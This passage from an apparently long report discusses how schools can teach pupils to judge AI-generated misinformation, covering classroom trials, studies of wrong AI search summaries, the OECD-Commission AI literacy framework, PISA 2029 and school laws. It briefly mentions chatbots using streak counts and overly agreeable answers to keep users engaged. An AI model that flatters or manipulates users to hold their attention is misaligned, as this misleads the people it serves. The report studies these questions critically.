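Neither trial is reported to have tested pupils on AI-made content. Amar says such courses still need to be adapted to AI-generated misinformation. Nygren argues, in Foreign Press' *New Study Finds Gaming Against Disinformation Helps Students Spot Fake News*, that learning manipulation techniques matters more now because people can hardly ever spot a deepfake. Kim and Kim's test showed that this overstates the problem for portraits. But the techniques stay the same whether a person or a program writes the post, and the political result from Bihar suggests people can apply what they learned to unfamiliar material.

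Inoculation doesn't prepare pupils for false claims made without manipulation, however. The false article about hot springs in Tasmania used none of the six techniques in Bad News. It didn't stir up anger or attack anyone, so a pupil trained to look for manipulation would have found nothing wrong with it. Lateral reading would have caught the mistake, as long as the pupil's search led to a map or a local source rather than another chatbot's answer.

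Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested how the AI summaries above search results affect people's checking. They gave 261 adults a medical question to research, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second saw the same kind of results below an AI summary that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A third also saw the wrong summary, but could talk to a chatbot that coached them in lateral reading without giving the answer.

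| What people saw | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 85.2% | 65.9% |
| Results and a wrong AI summary | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Results, a wrong AI summary and a coaching chatbot | 42.4% | 52.2% |

The wrong summary clearly did harm. The coaching chatbot did not produce a significant improvement, and the nine-point difference between the two groups that saw the wrong summary could easily be chance. People spent about three minutes on average talking to the coach, and then fewer than half opened any page, so its advice about checking seems to have replaced checking. Several were annoyed that it kept asking questions, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

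Overall, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Part of this gap arose because the people who saw no wrong summary were also the most likely to open pages. Searching also introduced a bias, because snippets that answered "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked on the "yes" ones. Most people were therefore right about melatonin, which does help with jet lag, and wrong about traction, which does not help back pain. The participants were adults with an average age of 44, so younger people might behave differently.

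People also check chatbot answers differently from web pages. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults use both Google and Bing Chat (now Copilot) to research questions such as whether a detox diet is safe. Everyone consulted at least three sources when using Google, while half clicked on the links Bing Chat supplied, mainly to check whether it had summarised them correctly. Nobody asked Bing Chat why it had chosen those sources or whether scientists agreed.

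Opening a chatbot's links is worthwhile because chatbots do misreport the pages they cite. But it is not lateral reading, because the chatbot has already chosen the sources, and an accurate summary of three bad websites would pass this check. Source quality also varies by chatbot. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, and Perplexity cited the most credible sources. The study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues was small and dates from summer 2023, when few people had used chatbots much, so habits may have changed.

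Anna Buchner, a sociologist who interviewed Polish teenagers, told a meeting reported by Polskie Radio that young people increasingly use ChatGPT to check facts and assume it is always right. When lateral reading calls for checking a claim against another source, they use the chatbot as that source.

No classroom trial yet seems to have had pupils check sources written by AI. Agreement between such sources is weak evidence, as it is between sites that copy one another. If five travel sites use similar chatbots to describe the same village, they may all mention a spring that does not exist, and a pupil who compares the sites will find that they agree. Pupils then have to look for someone who could know, such as a person who has been there or an office that keeps the records.

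The Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* explains how chatbots produce information and has students check a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. A class could extend the exercise by having half the students open the links in a chatbot's answer and report whether those pages support it. The other half would research the same question without the chatbot, noting who wrote each page and how that person would know. If the links support an answer that the second group finds to be wrong, the class will see why checking a chatbot's own sources is not enough.

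## The international framework for AI literacy

Pupils in Bihar and Sweden had their lessons through research trials, but most other pupils will learn about AI-generated misinformation only if it is in their curriculum. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission have published a joint list of what pupils should learn about AI. The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI in 2029. Neither the list nor the test requires schools to teach the subject.

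### Where the framework and the test stand

The OECD and the Commission released a draft of the framework in May 2025. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on it and that the final version appeared on 18 June 2026. The final version has 19 competences, down from 22 in the draft.

The final text, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), sorts the competences into four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom activity for each. The introduction to the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), states that the framework is not binding and that teachers can't realistically cover everything in equal depth and should choose what suits their pupils.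 A school could therefore follow the framework whether it spent several hours on deepfakes or none.

The test will be part of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science across countries. Each round also has an extra subject, which in 2029 will be Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. The OECD published a first draft of the plan for it early this year (Media and Learning, 2026), and the experts will revise the draft after a pilot study and a field trial. ACER, an Australian research council, will run PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies. Countries can leave out the extra subject, and in 2022 only 64 of the 81 participating countries had results for it. The pupils who will sit the 2029 test are now 12 or 13.

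### What pupils should learn about false content

The framework deals most directly with AI systems' own mistakes. One competence is to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". In the intermediate-level activity, pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check AI-generated restaurant recommendations from the teacher for outdated or invented entries. This would be good practice for cases like the Tasmanian hot springs. It also has an advantage over a quiz of fakes, because some of the restaurants will be real and pupils have to accept those.

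Deliberate deception gets less attention. Misinformation on social media appears as an example in the advanced activity for a competence about bias, but no competence focuses on recognising false content made by others. Another competence covers how AI can protect or violate "content authenticity", but its three activities are about copyright, credit and originality, not watermarks or signed photographs. The background knowledge includes the point that AI makes it harder to tell fact from fiction. The section on skills reasonably gives making deepfakes as an example of AI use that can harm others, but it leaves teachers to explain why a labelled deepfake of a consenting principal might be acceptable.

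The planned PISA test gives more weight to false content. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, divide media and AI literacy into five competences. One of them, "analyse and evaluate", is the ability to "critically assess the purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of content made by people or by AI. The experts recommend giving this competence a quarter of the testing time. In the draft's example task, students judge a news page in a simulated web browser. They can open a new tab, type their own search terms and compare several sites, so they have a chance to read laterally.

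Another of the five competences concerns ethics, and the draft's examples include deciding whether to forward a questionable meme and whether to speak up when something feels wrong. The test could show whether students know what they ought to do in such cases, but it will be a much poorer guide to what they actually do.

### UNESCO and the rules that bind schools

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its own AI framework for students in 2024. It has 12 competences across three levels and four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques, and AI system design. None of the 12 titles mentions false content, so a teacher would probably cover it under "safe and responsible use". UNESCO gives more weight to designing AI systems, so its framework is more useful for planning a computing course than a lesson on viral pictures. Schools do not have to follow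 it either.

Laws and official guidance do bind schools, but they differ a great deal in what they require:

| Requirement | Who must act | What it covers on false content |
|---|---|---|
| England's guidance on relationships, sex and health education, in force since September 2026 | All secondary schools | How people use deepfakes, the harm they do and how to identify them |
| Illinois's media literacy law, in force since the 2022–23 school year | Public high schools | Whether sources are trustworthy and media messages authentic |
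| California's AI literacy law, passed in 2024 | The state's curriculum commission | AI's limitations and ethics, in general terms |

The English guidance is statutory, so a school needs a good reason to depart from it. It is the only one of the three that mentions deepfakes, and it requires schools to teach pupils how to identify them. That requirement has the weakest evidence behind it, because tips about visible flaws go out of date and can make pupils distrust real photographs. A school could meet the requirement more safely by teaching pupils to check where a clip came from.

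Illinois requires a unit of instruction but does not fix its length, and the law does not mention AI, so a school could comply with lessons on advertising and newspapers. California's law requires the commission to consider adding AI literacy when it next revises its guidance for mathematics, science and history, but does not require schools to teach anything. A headline that a state "requires AI literacy" can therefore mean that schools must teach a unit or only that a commission must consider the subject.

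### The case for teaching it

The argument for giving the subject a place in the curriculum has four premises:

1. Pupils meet AI-generated misinformation.
2. They also make AI-generated content, some of which misleads or hurts people.
3. They can learn to judge it.
4. School reaches pupils whom other help would miss.

There is good evidence that pupils encounter AI-generated misinformation. Most American teenagers use chatbots to search for information, and chatbots still make mistakes. However, nobody knows how much of what pupils see is false.

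The American and Australian surveys found that pupils make AI content too, including a few deepfakes. Most of what they make is probably harmless. But a pupil who clones a classmate's voice needs to understand consent, and practice in spotting fakes doesn't teach that. No trial yet seems to have tested whether lessons reduce the number of harmful deepfakes pupils make.

Evidence that pupils can learn to judge false content is limited. In Bihar, several hours of teaching spread over weeks improved teenagers' judgement of news and health claims, and the gain lasted for months. In Sweden, neither a single lesson on misinformation nor extra lessons in source criticism made a significant difference when researchers tested the students later. Very few classroom trials have tested pupils on AI-made content, and those that did were small or had serious flaws.

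The claim about reach is plausible but mostly untested. Parents often don't know that their children use chatbots, so many pupils will get little help at home. The Bihar course took place after school and many pupils missed sessions, so lessons in school hours would probably reach more of them. These lessons may not help everyone equally, because, as Vargas-Madriz and colleagues point out, students who don't read fluently can't be expected to think critically about what they read.

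Even if all four premises are true, they do not prove that schools should teach the subject. Schools could make the same argument for teaching first aid or money management. The argument also needs the premise that an hour spent on this subject does more good than the hour it replaces, and most of the objections attack that premise.

### Whether lessons in doubt backfire

In 2018 the American researcher danah boyd gave a talk called "You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?" She argued that much media literacy teaching trains pupils to doubt, which is also what propagandists want. The Russian state broadcaster RT, for example, used the slogan "Question More". Pupils who have learned to ask who paid for a story and what it leaves out can put those questions to a newspaper, a vaccine leaflet or their teacher. If they then research the matter alone, they may find a data void, a search topic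 with little reliable content, that propagandists have already filled. She also argued that people disagree about what counts as good evidence, so telling everyone to think critically will not bring them to the same conclusion.

Some lessons make students doubt true information, as boyd feared. After one in Croatia, most students took a real photograph for a fake. But the Bihar course did not cause a lasting loss of belief in true stories, and learning to consult outside sources made adults believe more true news. Schools can therefore answer this part of the objection by teaching pupils to confirm claims as well as debunk them, and by including true items in every test.

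The PISA draft does not fully address the risk of teaching students to distrust everything. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want students to approach media messages with scepticism, but none of their three levels for "analyse and evaluate" explicitly includes recognising a true claim as true. If the finished test gave marks mainly for catching falsehoods, a country that taught its pupils to distrust everything could rank highly, and other countries might copy its lessons. A balanced mixture of true and false items would prevent this.

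boyd's point about evidence is harder to answer. If a pupil's family trusts a preacher more than a doctor, lateral reading will not settle which of them to believe. A teacher can at least have pupils explain what would make them trust somebody less, and ask whether they apply the same standard to people they like.

### Whether schools are cleaning up after companies

On one view, AI literacy lessons make it easier for companies to sell unreliable products and shift the blame to children, who are least able to bear it. A company earns money from a chatbot that invents facts, and publicly paid teachers then spend hours training children to spot the false claims. When a child is fooled anyway, people can say the child should have checked.

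The companies also have some influence on the lessons. CodeAI, the American nonprofit that managed the drafting of the OECD and Commission framework, was formerly called Code.org and has taken donations from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The expert group included an employee of the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025. These ties do not show that anyone softened the text, but a teacher could reasonably ask who took part in the drafting. One activity has pupils study how chatbots may use "streak" counts and overly agreeable answers to keep people engaged, a topic that chatbot companies would not have been eager to suggest.

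The usual reply is that schools teach children to cross the road even though carmakers have to fit brakes. Both protections are needed because each sometimes fails. European law now requires companies to mark AI output, but marks get lost and people who want to deceive avoid them, so pupils would need some judgement even if every company behaved well. At the same time, nobody would accept road safety lessons as a substitute for brakes, and a lesson that covers only what the user should have done wrongly implies that the user is solely responsible. Pupils can discuss both what the company owed the hikers on Mount Shasta and what the hikers should have packed.

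A policy brief on Lebanon, *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Keyrouz, 2026), gives a view of this question from outside Europe and North America. Almost all the experts behind both documents work in those two regions, and the only exceptions, in the group that wrote the framework, are from Uruguay. Keyrouz surveyed 36 Lebanese students and interviewed four. All 36 said they had seen something online in the past three months that they thought might be fake, doctored or made by AI. Asked what they usually did about such content, 23 students (64%) chose ignoring it and six (17%) chose reporting it.

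The sample is far too small to represent Lebanese students, and students who suspect something may be wrong about it. The interviews are more informative. Some students could describe ways to check a post but doubted that reporting one would make any difference, and another lesson on checking would not solve that problem. Keyrouz therefore recommends practical lessons alongside simpler reporting tools, better feedback from platforms, and human reviewers where language or local context matters. Software, or a person who does not know Lebanese Arabic, may miss a joke in it.

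The students who ignored suspicious content may also have been acting sensibly. A post that nobody shares, comments on or argues with spreads less, and Vargas-Madriz and colleagues count ignoring low-quality material as a useful strategy. But ignoring a suspicious post can do harm if it turns out to be a genuine warning or a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Pupils could sort a few posts into those they would ignore, check or report, and compare their reasons.

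### Time and teachers

School timetables are full, so adding a topic means cutting something else. Based on the latest PISA results, the OECD (2026) reported that reading skills are declining, particularly the ability to tell fact from opinion and to evaluate information critically. If weak reading is the underlying problem, time spent on reading might do more against misinformation than the same time spent on deepfakes.

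Many teachers are not ready either. The German edition of the framework cites a 2024 OECD survey in which only a third of teachers used AI and three-quarters said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Almost 40% had received some training. The OECD and European Union acknowledge that expecting schools to add AI literacy without time and money for training would add to the strain on teachers. *From Awareness to Action* also found limited AI expertise among media lecturers at five universities in Lebanon, which the survey did not cover, so some of the people who would train the next teachers and journalists need training themselves.

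The successful courses in Bihar and in an American school district each took only about six hours, or about 0.7% of a school year of roughly 900 hours. Some of those hours need not displace other teaching, because a history class that already compares sources can include an AI-written account of the same event, which also gives pupils reading practice. The PISA reading test will include some AI-generated texts in 2029.

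The shortage of prepared teachers is a better reason for delay. The Bihar course used specially chosen teachers, and nobody has shown that ordinary teachers there would do as well, but the American lessons in lateral reading worked with the district's own teachers. Teachers can show pupils how to find out who runs a website without knowing how a diffusion model works, so a school short of expertise could start with checking sources and add technical lessons once it has someone to teach them.

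### Lessons that go out of date

International bodies work more slowly than AI companies. The final version of the framework appeared thirteen months after the draft, and pupils will take the 2029 PISA test four years after the draft. A 2021 lesson that taught pupils to spot AI-generated portraits by flaws in teeth and earrings would already mislead them about today's portraits. Similarly, a test written around one kind of chatbot could measure skills that pupils no longer use.

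The framework doesn't name specific tools, which keeps it from becoming outdated but also makes it vague. Deciding whether to accept an AI answer will still matter in 2029, whatever tool produces it. However, teachers have to supply current examples, which take time to prepare. A school can limit this work by keeping the same method, such as asking who could know whether a claim is true, and replacing only the claims.

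Teaching methods can also become outdated. Lateral reading assumes that pupils will find independent sources when they search, but search results may now begin with an AI summary that is wrong. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recognise this problem and want students to combine lateral reading with methods for dealing with invented AI answers, but they do not describe those methods in detail. Some ethical questions need less revision, such as whether it is wrong to use somebody's voice without permission, because the answer does not depend on which program copied it.

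### Computing lessons or every subject

Schools can teach AI-generated misinformation in computing lessons, as part of AI ethics, or across all subjects, as media literacy. Computing is a practical choice because it is already on many timetables and its teachers can explain why a language model invents a birthday or why an image generator does not check facts. Pupils who understand this have a reason to expect errors, while those who have only heard that chatbots make mistakes may think the next version has solved the problem.

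But computing classes do not reach everyone. According to Code.org's 2024 figures, about 60% of US public high schools offered a basic computer science course, and about 6% of high school students were taking one in a given year. A lesson on AI-generated misinformation in these courses would mostly reach pupils who chose the subject and may already know more than their classmates. Computing teachers may also be unused to leading ethical debates.

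Supporters of the other approach point out that checking a claim takes knowledge of its subject. A biology teacher, for example, can explain why the claim that papaya leaves cure dengue needs to be tested in a trial. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues suggest activities for eight subjects. History classes could debate how deepfakes affect the value of recordings as evidence, and language classes could compare reports of one event from different countries. The European Commission's *Guidelines for teachers and educators on tackling disinformation* (2026), which cover generative AI, also encourage teachers at every level to draw on their specialist knowledge.

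Finland has gone furthest in this direction. Its national curriculum makes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce many kinds of text, part of every subject. Finland often comes first in a European ranking of media literacy, but the ranking combines measures such as press freedom, reading scores and trust, so it can't show that the lessons caused the result. The Swedish students also practised checking information in several subjects, without a measurable gain. A topic spread across all subjects is also easy to skip. If ten subjects shared the six hours, each would have 36 minutes, and nobody would notice if a teacher under exam pressure left them out.

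Vargas-Madriz and colleagues argue that media literacy and AI literacy depend on each other, because media literacy alone risks going out of date and AI literacy alone risks becoming too technical.

The trials do not directly compare teaching the topic in computing with teaching it across all subjects. The best evidence from an ordinary school district is for lessons in a compulsory government course. For now, a school could sensibly make one teacher responsible for about six hours of lessons in a course that all pupils take, such as civics or English, with a computing teacher helping to explain how the models work. Pupils could then practise in other subjects. The school would know who was supposed to teach the topic and could test pupils on it a few months later.
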